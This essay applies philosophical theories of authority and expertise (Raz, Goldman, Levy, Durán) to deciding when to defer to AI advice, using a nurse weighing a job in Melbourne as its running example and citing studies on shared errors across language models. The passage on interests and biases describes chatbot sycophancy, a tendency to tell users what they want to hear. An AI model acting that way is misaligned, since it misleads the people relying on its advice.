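# Knowing when an AI system is a better judge of your reasons than you are

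## What must be true, and what must be known, before deferring to an AI

To defer to someone is to let their judgement settle a question in place of one's own, as patients often do with doctors. Many people now defer to AI systems. They ask a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous, which pension to choose or whether to leave a job, and then do what it recommends. This is sensible if the system judges the matter better than they would, but it is hard for them to tell whether it does, because the people with most to gain from a better judge tend to know least about the subject.

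Philosophers worked out much of the theory with governments in mind. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz restated the service conception, an account he had been developing since the 1970s and which *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) ranks as the most prominent theory of legitimate authority. It holds that an authority has a rightful claim on people only if it serves them by helping them do what they already had good reason to do. Raz was writing about commands and duties, whereas an AI system mostly gives advice. But he grouped obeying an authority with taking advice and using technical devices, because in each case people use their own judgement to choose what to rely on, so his test carries over well enough to AI.

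### Raz's conditions

Suppose a nurse in Manchester is offered a two-year post at a hospital in Melbourne. She describes the offer to an AI system and asks whether to accept.

Under the normal justification condition, she may defer to the system if following its directives would make her conform better to the reasons that apply to her than following her own judgement would. Raz treats reasons as facts, so a contract clause that requires her to repay her moving costs if she leaves early counts against accepting, whether or not she has read it.

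The condition is comparative, not absolute. A system that gives bad advice on a third of such offers meets it if she would choose badly on half of them, while one that errs once in twenty fails if she errs once in thirty. The result also varies with the person and the subject. She may do better by following the system on a visa question, while her cousin, a migration lawyer, might do worse, and she may herself do worse by following it on whether she would be lonely. A system that meets the condition may also stop meeting it if she spends a month reading, Australia changes its rules, or the company replaces the model behind the chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) describes the result as piecemeal, because an authority binds only those who would do better by following it, and only where they would. For that reason Raz doubted that any state has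 all the authority it claims. A general claim that AI "judges better than people" deserves the same doubt until someone specifies which people, on what subjects and when.

The dependence condition requires the verdict to rest on reasons that already apply to the nurse. A system that a recruitment agency had tuned to fill vacancies would fail this condition even if it happened to give her good advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a starker case, taken from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he is so bad at the work that production will slow. He serves his own reasons best by following their orders, so the normal justification condition seems to hold, yet it sounds perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him. If dependence is a strict requirement, as Kirby takes it to be, the case is much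 less troubling, because the Nazis give their orders without regard to George's reasons.

The independence condition adds that on some matters, such as choosing one's friends, deciding for oneself can be more important than deciding well.

Raz's remaining idea is pre-emption. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates it with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The board has weighed the members' reasons for and against the toys, and its rule now replaces those reasons. A member who merely adds the rule to her own list of pros and cons is not deferring in Raz's sense, though some philosophers think she should treat a better judge's verdict that way. The rule does not replace every kind of reason. For example, a manager's instruction can displace an employee's view that another method would be quicker without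 displacing the objection that the task is dangerous.

None of this gives software a right to be obeyed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gave the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following the adviser's instructions. He argued that the client may be foolish to ignore them but isn't accountable to the adviser for doing so. Raz could reply that the adviser offers only conditional recommendations, or that the independence condition protects the client's choice. Which reply is better hardly matters to the nurse, who wants to know whether deferring would be wise.

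### Whether the person must be able to know

All of these conditions could hold without the nurse being able to find out. Raz therefore added the knowability condition, which says that an authority exists only if the people under it can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. Without such beliefs, he argued, their trust in it is haphazard. Something counts as knowable if an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would yield the knowledge, so the amount of checking required depends on the stakes. The nurse needs to do almost no checking of the system's reliability before trusting it on which adapter fits an Australian socket, but a good deal before deferring to it on a decision about two years of her life.

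Kirby separates two parts of this requirement. The person must actually believe that the authority meets the conditions, and an appropriate inquiry must be able to justify that belief, whether or not she has carried it out. In a 1998 essay, Raz allowed that people may recognise an authority by reflecting on concrete events, without being able to say what persuaded them. This makes the first part easier to meet for someone who has simply found a chatbot helpful for a year.

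People can do what reason favours out of fear, or because someone has manipulated them, which raises the question of why belief should matter. Kirby answers on Raz's behalf that authority is a tool for people who are trying to act well. The nurse remains self-reliant when she defers, provided that she used her own judgement in deciding to do so.

Kirby then shows that other writings by Raz support the opposite view. In his 1998 essay "Disagreement in Politics", Raz defended the authority of a government that acts on a true view of the good life, even over citizens who reject that view and would go on rejecting it. In "Government by Consent", he held that consent adds almost nothing once an authority meets the conditions. If consent adds so little, it is hard to see what belief could add.

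Kirby considers and rejects several ways of reconciling the texts. One is that actual belief is unnecessary as long as honest inquiry would bring everyone to agree, but long inquiry into abortion and animal rights has only hardened the disagreement. Another is that it is enough if people of normal capacities could come to know. If "normal" means average, the majority's mistakes would limit a government that is in fact right. If it means able to see the truth, the requirement is empty. A third is that dissenters could know "in principle". Suppose that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory were true and that his opponent John Rawls could not believe it after thorough inquiry. Kirby says Rawls could have believed it only in the sense that he could have if he had been someone else, and in that sense Kirby's dog could have believed it too.

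Raz therefore has to choose whether to keep the belief requirement. If he keeps it, authority is compatible with self-reliance, but a government has no authority over citizens who cannot see that it is legitimate. Dropping it preserves the government's authority over those citizens, but they lose the assurance that they are acting on their own judgement. An institution that wants to use an AI system on people who distrust it faces the same choice. A hospital might be right that its system allocates beds better than the doctors do. If the doctors must be able to know this, the hospital needs more than being right to bind them to the system's decisions. Without that requirement, the hospital may bind them, but it cannot also tell them that they are still relying on themselves.

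Brinkmann, in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues against making legitimacy depend on what ordinary people can find out. Extreme injustice destroys a government's legitimacy, but people of average abilities who live amid it can fail to see it, so they may be unable to tell that their government is illegitimate. The argument is strong for governments, because a government can have or lack the right to rule without its subjects being able to tell. It is less useful for choosing an adviser. Even if an AI system is a better judge than the nurse, she cannot use that fact to choose between one system and another, or between a system and herself, if she cannot detect it. For voluntary deference, Raz's requirement seems right, at least in the form that she must be able to find out whether the system is the better judge.

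### Placani's doubts

Placani doubts that people can satisfy the knowability condition even when they try. Part of her argument relies on the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means acting as if it were true because one has good reason to. A person can do either without the other. In an example she cites from Michael Bratman, someone feels sure that a tall ladder is stable but will not act on that belief until she has checked it. Scientists do the reverse when they work with a theory they do not think is true. Placani argues that the normal justification condition supports only acceptance, so it gives the nurse reason to treat the system as if it had authority but no reason to believe that it does.

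The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the best reply, in answer to a similar objection from Darwall. On Raz's account, to be under a duty is just to have a reason of the right kind, one that displaces competing reasons. There is no further fact behind the "as if", so whoever knows that she has such a reason knows that she is under the authority. The doubt has even less force with an AI adviser, because the nurse needs to believe that she would choose better by following the system, and that is an ordinary claim for which there can be evidence. Placani's point about mistakes is stronger. If the nurse's belief is false, it explains why she followed the system and perhaps excuses her, but it does not justify what she did.

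Her next doubt is about values that people cannot rank. To apply the independence condition, the nurse must compare the worth of choosing well with the worth of choosing for herself, and there may be no common measure. Raz conceded that in such cases it is undetermined whether a person is subject to authority. His partial answer was that the two concerns are connected, since people value their own judgement largely because its purpose is to get things right. The comparison is also often easy. For example, a yacht club member who doesn't care about water toys loses little by letting the board decide about them. The nurse does care who decides where she lives, so the doubt applies to her choice as a whole, but hardly at all to the tax questions within it.

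Placani's last complaint is that Raz never says what "right reason" is. People with different values and traditions will disagree about whether an authority has brought them closer to it. Pre-emption makes this worse, because a person who has set aside her own reasons may have nothing left to check the verdict against. Placani anticipates the reply that authorities are useful precisely because their subjects need not know what right reason requires. She responds that subjects must still be able to test whether an authority has brought them closer to it. That response is fair, but the test requires only some cases in which people with different values would agree on what counts as success, not a full theory of reason. There are many such cases, such as whether a visa was granted. A person can examine them before or after she defers, without reopening every verdict. Placani's complaint still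 holds where no agreed cases exist.

### What a novice has to go on

Much the same difficulty arises with human advisers, where it is called the novice–expert problem. Someone without expertise must work out which apparent expert to trust. The nurse cannot tell whether the system's answers on Australian tax are right, because if she could, she would hardly need them. A second opinion helps only if she has some reason to trust its source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

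One kind of evidence is the AI's track record, a list of its past judgements compared with what turned out to be right. A track record covers a domain, a range of questions that draw on the same knowledge and skill, and success in one domain may mean little in another. Even within a domain, a nurse who asks the AI about moving to Australia has to decide which past cases resemble hers. Those cases are her reference class, and she applies their success rate to her own case. She could include everyone who asked about moving to Australia, only nurses, or only nurses with an ailing parent at home. The AI can be right 90% of the time in the widest group and much less often in the narrowest.

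She would also like to know when to doubt a particular answer. That depends on whether the system is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Even a perfectly calibrated system can be useless, though. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions were yes, a system that gave every question a 50% chance of yes would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help her answer any of them.

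AI systems are also opaque, meaning that their users do not know, and often cannot know, the relevant steps in the process. Her cousin can take her through the visa rules line by line. An AI system can give an explanation too, but she cannot see whether it matches the process that produced the answer.

### Three questions about the job in Melbourne

The system must give accurate answers about the field, and this is the easiest condition to check. Questions about visa classes, the registration of foreign nurses, tax and rents all have right answers, and somebody can compare the system's answers with them.

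The AI has only what she typed about her situation. She may have left out that her father has started forgetting names, or that she once took a job in Leeds and came home after five months, because neither seemed relevant to a question about Australia. The AI's record on visa questions doesn't show whether it has the facts that matter about her. A longer conversation would help, but she would still have to judge whether something she hadn't mentioned would have changed the answer.

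The normal justification condition is met when following the system would lead a person to a better choice than deciding alone. Greater accuracy about the field is not enough to meet it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good choice requires being right about both the field and her situation, and that errors about one are independent of errors about the other. The system is right about the field 95% of the time and about her situation 60% of the time. She is right about the field 70% of the time and about her situation 90% of the time. Following the system then yields a good choice in 57% of cases (0.95 × 0.60), while deciding alone yields one in 63% (0.70 × 0.90), so she should not let the system choose even though it is much more accurate about the field.

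If she takes the facts about Australia from the system and judges the rest herself, her chance of being right is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which is better than if she defers entirely or not at all. She is still deferring, but only where it helps. If she had to hand over the whole decision or none of it, she should follow the system only if its chance of judging her situation correctly were above roughly 66%, and she has no track record from which to estimate that chance.

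## Philosophical analysis: how a novice can recognise an expert, and whether it works for AI

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) takes up this novice–expert problem for the case in which two apparent experts contradict each other. The philosopher John Hardwig had described trust in experts as blind, but Goldman thought a layperson could do better by gathering evidence about the experts rather than about their subject. His five kinds of evidence are the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals of people who certify experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

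The nurse from Manchester has the same problem if two AI systems disagree about whether she must sit a further exam before she can work in Melbourne. Goldman's evidence would help her choose between the systems, but it would not necessarily show whether either one is a better judge than she is, which is what Raz's test requires. This limitation matters a great deal when she asks whether to go, but hardly matters for the exam question, because she has no view of her own on it and any system that beats guessing will do.

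### Arguments

An expert's argument can persuade a novice in two ways. She may see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Goldman thought this difficult because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. She may instead judge the person making the argument. If one expert answers every objection and the rival leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman added that quick, smooth replies are also a sign of greater knowledge, but he was hesitant about this because a well-coached witness replies that way too.

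Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that a well-prepared debater will always outshine a real expert who isn't also a good debater. A language model is a well-prepared debater on nearly every subject. The nurse can test this by asking one system for the best case that she needs the exam and then, in a new conversation, for the best case that she doesn't. If both convince her, she can't tell which is true by how convincing they are.

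*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this by putting 737 questions that needed written answers to 15 models. The study scored each answer for how directly it addressed the question and how well its facts matched an expert's answer. Models with more responsive answers tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46). The responsiveness scores all lay between 0.73 and 0.82, so that correlation may not mean much, but responsiveness clearly didn't help a reader pick the more accurate model. Only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong norm or did not exist. The models had no internet access, and a system that looks up the law may do better. A novice can at least check in a minute whether a cited article exists, though not whether it supports the conclusion.

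Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that a text by an expert human is itself some evidence that its view deserves thought, and stronger evidence than a text by a language model. This might be because a human expert spends hours on an argument and risks some reputation, whereas an AI system will argue for whatever its user asks with almost no effort.

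### Agreement by other experts

Further opinions give a novice no new evidence if they only copy the first, however many there are. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right nine times in ten, so is every follower, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers.

He proved the point with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nurse starts out thinking it equally likely that she does and doesn't need the exam. The first system answers yes in 80% of the cases where yes is true and in 20% of the cases where it is false. A yes therefore multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.20, or 4, and her confidence rises from 50% to 80%. If a second system also answers yes, it multiplies the odds again, by this ratio:

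(chance that the second agrees when the first is right) ÷ (chance that the second agrees when the first is wrong)

If the second system is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, the ratio is again 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and her confidence rises to 94%. If the second system instead repeats the first one's answer 90% of the time, whether or not that answer is right, the ratio is 0.90/0.90, or 1, and her confidence stays at 80%. Goldman calls such an expert a non-discriminating reflector. Agreement at a lower rate also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong. Real cases often fall in between. A second system that agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when it is wrong multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises her confidence to 86%.

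A second expert's agreement can add evidence for a view if that expert reached it independently or examined the first expert's reasons in a way that would have exposed a mistake. Scientists often do one or the other, so Goldman allowed that a novice may give weight to near-unanimity among them. Language models have learned from much of the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways, so we can't assume that they reach their answers independently.

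### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on one set of four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. For 349 models on another set, mostly of ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate, even if their developers were different. In the Colombian test, which used newer models, those that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though that figure is not directly comparable with the rates for pairs.

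*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of AI models is worth when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would hardly ever have been unanimous and wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately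 included items that divide people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a quite different task, comparing pairs of answers.

Consulting models from different families may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models, reading each one's verdict from its internal activity rather than its text. Pairing models across families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. The correlation can fall more than the share does because shared errors also depend on how often each model errs. If one model accepts 10% of false claims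 and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent, and at most 5% however correlated their errors are. That maximum is the more accurate model's error rate, so a more accurate second model can help more than one that is merely different.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a still higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of older models from three developers that forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. That figure is misleadingly high because Spiro defined error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. By that measure, two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had read nothing in common.

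The models don't always fail together, either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models it covered failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, but that none of 130 graduate-level science questions was missed by all 52 models. Still, a right answer from one model is of little use to a novice who can't tell which model is right. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian multiple-choice questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting can still help someone who doesn't know which model is best, though Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average was about 75%.

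Asking one system the same question repeatedly is a poor way to check its answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests that collected 50 answers to each of many hard science questions. When GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

A second system is more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. If two systems contradict each other about the exam, at least one is wrong, and the nurse knows she has to look it up. She can also test a single system by asking in one conversation whether it is true that she needs the exam, and in another whether it is true that she doesn't. If the system accepts both statements, she can tell without any expertise that it is wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues built a formal test on this principle. The test misses any system that accepts the false statement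 and rejects the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

### Appraisal by those who certify experts

Goldman treated degrees and licences as another form of agreement, because examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. AI has benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and audits, in which outsiders examine a system.

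A professional exam samples only a little of what a lawyer needs to do. It works tolerably well because people who have some of the necessary abilities tend to have the others. Someone who can answer hard questions about tax law, for example, can usually write a sound letter about it. The Colombian study suggests more caution with AI. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness in its written answers. These scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The models ranked in almost the same order on both formats (a rank correlation of 0.94). A client could therefore have used the multiple-choice exam to pick a system, but not to decide whether to rely on its written advice.

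Developers and researchers increasingly use one AI to grade another, but the graders share mistakes with the models they grade. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as grader overrated weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated models better than itself. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes three models that labelled 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions by what had gone wrong for the student. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus, so anyone who saw only their agreement with one another would have thought the labels reliable.

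### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may come from companies choosing to study the more promising drugs, but a novice can discount a company's report without knowing what causes the gap. Information about funding is often the easiest kind for her to get.

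An AI system has no career to protect, but its developer earns revenue from it and gains when people use it often and think well of it. The developer can also choose which of its own test results to publish. The nurse should therefore be wary when a chatbot compares itself with its rivals, but less so when it answers a question about her exam, because the developer gains nothing from either answer. Developers also have similar commercial interests, so considering those interests rarely helps her choose between two chatbots. Goldman saw the same difficulty in whole disciplines. A novice has trouble noticing a bias that everyone in a field shares, and that bias makes their agreement weaker evidence.

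Training adds another kind of bias, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) lists sycophancy among the features that bear on whether relying on an AI's word is justified. It is harder to allow for than a surgeon's preference for operating, which is always the same, because it favours whatever view the user already leans towards.

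The nurse can test for it, though, in a way she could never test a person. She describes the offer in two separate conversations with the same facts, sounding eager in one and reluctant in the other. Her eagerness is itself a reason to go, so the advice may reasonably shift a little. If the advice reverses, she has learned that the system was mostly reflecting her mood.

### Track record

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence, provided she can tell when the expert was right. He argued that a claim is esoteric, or beyond a novice's ability to check, only from a particular position. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, onlookers who know no astronomy can infer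 that she knows something they don't. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the fault can tell that the car starts after a repair, and since there are far more wrong repairs than right ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

A novice can eventually check much of what AI systems produce, as with the eclipse. She can see whether code runs or a forecast comes true, and the nursing regulator will tell the nurse whether she has to sit the exam. Other advice stays esoteric. If a system tells the nurse to hire a migration agent and the visa comes through, she won't learn whether it would have come through anyway. Levy makes this point about mechanics. Working brake pads show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy is right that anyone can see when ChatGPT breaks down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing, but a wrong answer about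 Colombian law can read just like a right one.

An AI's track record is far better than a person's in one respect, because anyone with access to the system can test it on a thousand old cases in an afternoon, vary the wording and let a sceptic repeat the test. A juror cannot retest an expert witness on thirty years of cases. The results also apply to every copy of that version of the AI in the same set-up, so one careful tester can serve millions of novices, provided the test includes enough cases to be statistically meaningful.

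However, a system may have seen the answers to old cases in training. The astronomer impresses people because she made her prediction before the eclipse. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as probably leaked because all three models had given the right answer more than 95% probability. Without those questions, the models' average squared error was about a third higher. The filter must also have removed some questions that the models got right without leakage, so the true effect of leakage is probably smaller. A record on questions that nobody could yet answer avoids the doubt about leakage.

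Goldman allows a novice who has verified a few experts to also trust the people those experts have trained or vouch for. A human adviser's good answers to questions that she can check, such as the visa, are only weak evidence that the adviser will be right about questions that she can't, such as whether to go. With an AI the evidence is weaker, because an AI's competence is less even and it can fail on a question that looks much like one it has just answered well.

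### The case for giving up on the criteria

Levy accepts that people use all five kinds of evidence, but he argues that using it well takes expertise, so it can't help someone who doesn't already know whom to trust. Counting the experts on each side, for example, is worth little unless they are suitably independent, and scientists properly depend on one another. They rely on co-authors whose work they could not repeat, and they dismiss lines of research because their colleagues have abandoned them. An outsider who suspects groupthink in glaciology would have to know how much deference is normal there, which may differ from the norm in linguistics. Funding is no easier to assess. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and it takes expertise to see why that money was corrupting when government grants were not.

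Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgement in another, as when an evolutionary virologist decides whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Trespassers are usually unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who adjudicates between experts does the same thing with even less knowledge. He thinks people instead extend trust they already have, from a university to its graduates or from a news channel to its guests. Climate sceptics do this too, but they start from worse sources. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) also argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

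Much of the pessimism comes from the choice of cases. Levy has in mind long-running disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which some participants work to confuse the public, and he acknowledges that disputes tend not to last where the record is clear. Few of the questions people ask an AI involve that kind of dispute. For example, nobody is trying to hide from the nurse whether she needs an exam. Levy also argues that if track records could settle these disputes, people would already have used them. That may be true of climate science, but a new AI model has no track record, and nobody has yet collected even the easy evidence about it. His argument about published records is stronger. A nurse who reads that a system answered 95% of registration questions correctly has not tested it herself, so her trust in the system depends on her trust in whoever did.

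Levy would therefore put less effort into coaching novices and more into building institutions that make the signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability. His precedent is commerce, where governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed substitutes for personal reputation once it no longer protected people buying from strangers. He wants similar institutions for knowledge, to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make genuine experts easier to find than charlatans. For AI, this suggests bodies that test systems on the public's behalf and whose approval developers cannot buy. The nurse would still have to decide whether to trust the testers, but monitoring one institution would be easier for her than monitoring dozens of changing systems. Levy concedes that such arrangements could give some people a great deal of power, which they would be tempted to abuse.

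### Whether an AI can be an expert at all

Goldman defined an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions from it. It is doubtful whether AI systems have beliefs. Most accounts of testimony also require the speaker to intend to communicate, and AI systems may lack that intention. If so, looking for signs of expertise in an AI might be a mistake from the start.

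The philosopher Rico Hauswald avoids this difficulty by starting from deference. Bell reports that Hauswald observes that people already defer to sources that have no beliefs or give no testimony, and defines epistemic authority (authority about what to believe) so that both humans and AI systems can qualify. This account is functional, meaning that a source's authority depends on the role it plays for the person who relies on it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, likewise holds that some AI systems qualify as authorities through their demonstrated reliability.

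Ferrario, Facchini and Termine take the opposite view in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that expertise requires understanding, along with intellectual abilities that AI systems do not show, and that accurate predictions are no substitute. On their account, a person who has mastered a system can form a "hybrid" agent with it that is both an expert and an authority. That may describe a radiologist who knows when the scanning software tends to go wrong. It doesn't help the nurse at home with her chatbot, because she cannot supply the understanding that the chatbot is supposed to lack. On this view, she would do better to ask a migration lawyer who uses a chatbot.

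Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026) raises a different objection to comparing AI with human experts. According to its PhilPeople summary, Boisseau disputes the idea that the same blind trust is appropriate for both because laypeople can't see inside the reasoning of either. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that an AI might be both a scientific instrument and an expert, two categories that people usually keep separate.

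For someone deciding whether to defer, the functional side of this dispute is stronger. A system could pass Raz's test without understanding anything. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* also separates the two ideas, because people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. Bell would leave the definitions as they are and treat an AI as if it were a human witness wherever the comparison helps, while keeping track of where the two differ.

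Human experts and AI systems may differ in whether they understand their field. Even if an authority does not need understanding, having it is evidence of reliability, because a person who understands a field can often tell when a case is unusual, and will slow down or ask for help. If an AI system lacks that ability, its good record on ordinary cases is weaker evidence of how it will handle unusual ones, and somebody has to test those separately.

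## Philosophical analysis: can reliability justify trust in reasoning that nobody can inspect?

Neither the nurse nor the engineers who built the AI system can follow how it arrives at its answer about her exam. In 2004, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give the example of a program that only prints "hello world". Someone who knows the computer's circuits can justify every step, but most people cannot.

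Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if no human could know all its relevant elements, and most large computations fit that definition. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. A person who checked one every second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years. Humphreys attributed this opacity to speed, since a person could in principle examine each step of a computation that ran slowly enough. But checking every step of a language model would show only that the arithmetic was correct, not whether the parameters encode the right rule about nurses' exams.

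Developers also keep many details of their systems secret. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, follow Jenna Burrell in distinguishing opacity that comes with scale from opacity due to secrecy or users' lack of technical training. Even if a court ordered developers to disclose the details and users were trained to understand them, nobody would be able to check 200 billion steps.

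### Reliability in place of inspection

People rely on many processes they cannot inspect, including their own eyesight. In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, someone with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows no optics and has never had an eye test.

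Durán and Formanek adapted the idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even if she has not followed the computation. But if she claims that the simulation is reliable, she must give reasons, which Goldman's theory does not require. Her reasons will rely on other methods, such as statistics, which someone may also question. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. This is a real gap, but it is not limited to computers. A laboratory that calibrates one thermometer against a better one has the same difficulty.

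They name four sources of such reasons, the strongest of which is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. A weather program can pass verification but fail validation if its equations are wrong.

Robustness analysis checks whether models built in different ways give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed simulated individuals, and the other treated the people in each area as evenly mixed. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but in the second it reached a 5–10% larger share of the population. The agreement supports the predicted timing, and the gap shows how much the assumption of even mixing affects the predicted size. Agreement between language models is weaker evidence, because they share so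 many errors.

The third source is a history of successes and failures with similar techniques. Failures can be as informative as successes. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software faults that its makers' testing had missed, which gave later programmers a clear example of what to test for. The last source is expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. It counts for more in climate science, where data are often too scarce to validate a model.

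Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of reliability indicator. Technical indicators include error rates and validation. Scientific indicators concern whether the system's concepts fit what researchers know about the subject. Social indicators are debate, testing and replication by other people. For example, after a system called BenevolentAI picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team accepted that limit.

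Durán thinks good technical performance is never enough by itself. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and it was about 95% accurate. Durán denies that it is reliable, because being a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that the network has no information about. This conclusion does not quite follow from his own definition, which counts an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time.

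A better objection is that high accuracy on those photographs doesn't show that the network would be reliable on the people the police would photograph. About 40% of the people in the set were criminals. Suppose the network classified 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else correctly, and the police used it in a town of 10,000 where one person in a hundred is a criminal. The network would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so 84% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Durán's point about concepts is still a useful warning. If there is no good reason why faces should reveal convictions, a tester should suspect that something about the photographs produced the score.

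### A mole classifier and a personal adviser

Two equally opaque systems can differ greatly in how much evidence of their reliability anyone could collect. Durán and Jongsma discuss classifiers that sort images of moles into melanomas and other kinds. The table compares such a classifier with the language model that advises the nurse about Melbourne.

| Evidence | Mole classifier | Language model advising on the job |
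|---|---|---|
| Verification | Engineers can check the code, but have no specification for the rule the network learned | The same |
| Validation | A laboratory can examine tissue from the mole | Regulators can confirm facts about exams and visas, but nobody can look up whether she should go |
| Robustness | Testers can vary the camera, the lighting and the skin colour | Testers can vary wording and tone, but cannot list everything a user might leave out |
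| History | Earlier classifiers did the same task | There are many past conversations, but few records of what happened next |
| Expert knowledge | Dermatologists know the whole task | Lawyers know the visa rules, but no profession covers the whole choice |
| Public scrutiny | Hospitals can repeat one another's studies | Researchers can repeat exam-style tests, but most real conversations are private |

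A hospital that buys the classifier must still find out whether anyone has collected this evidence on patients like its own. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, though he adds that reports found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' best judgement. A hospital could hardly assume that the local doctors were wrong, though they may sometimes have been.

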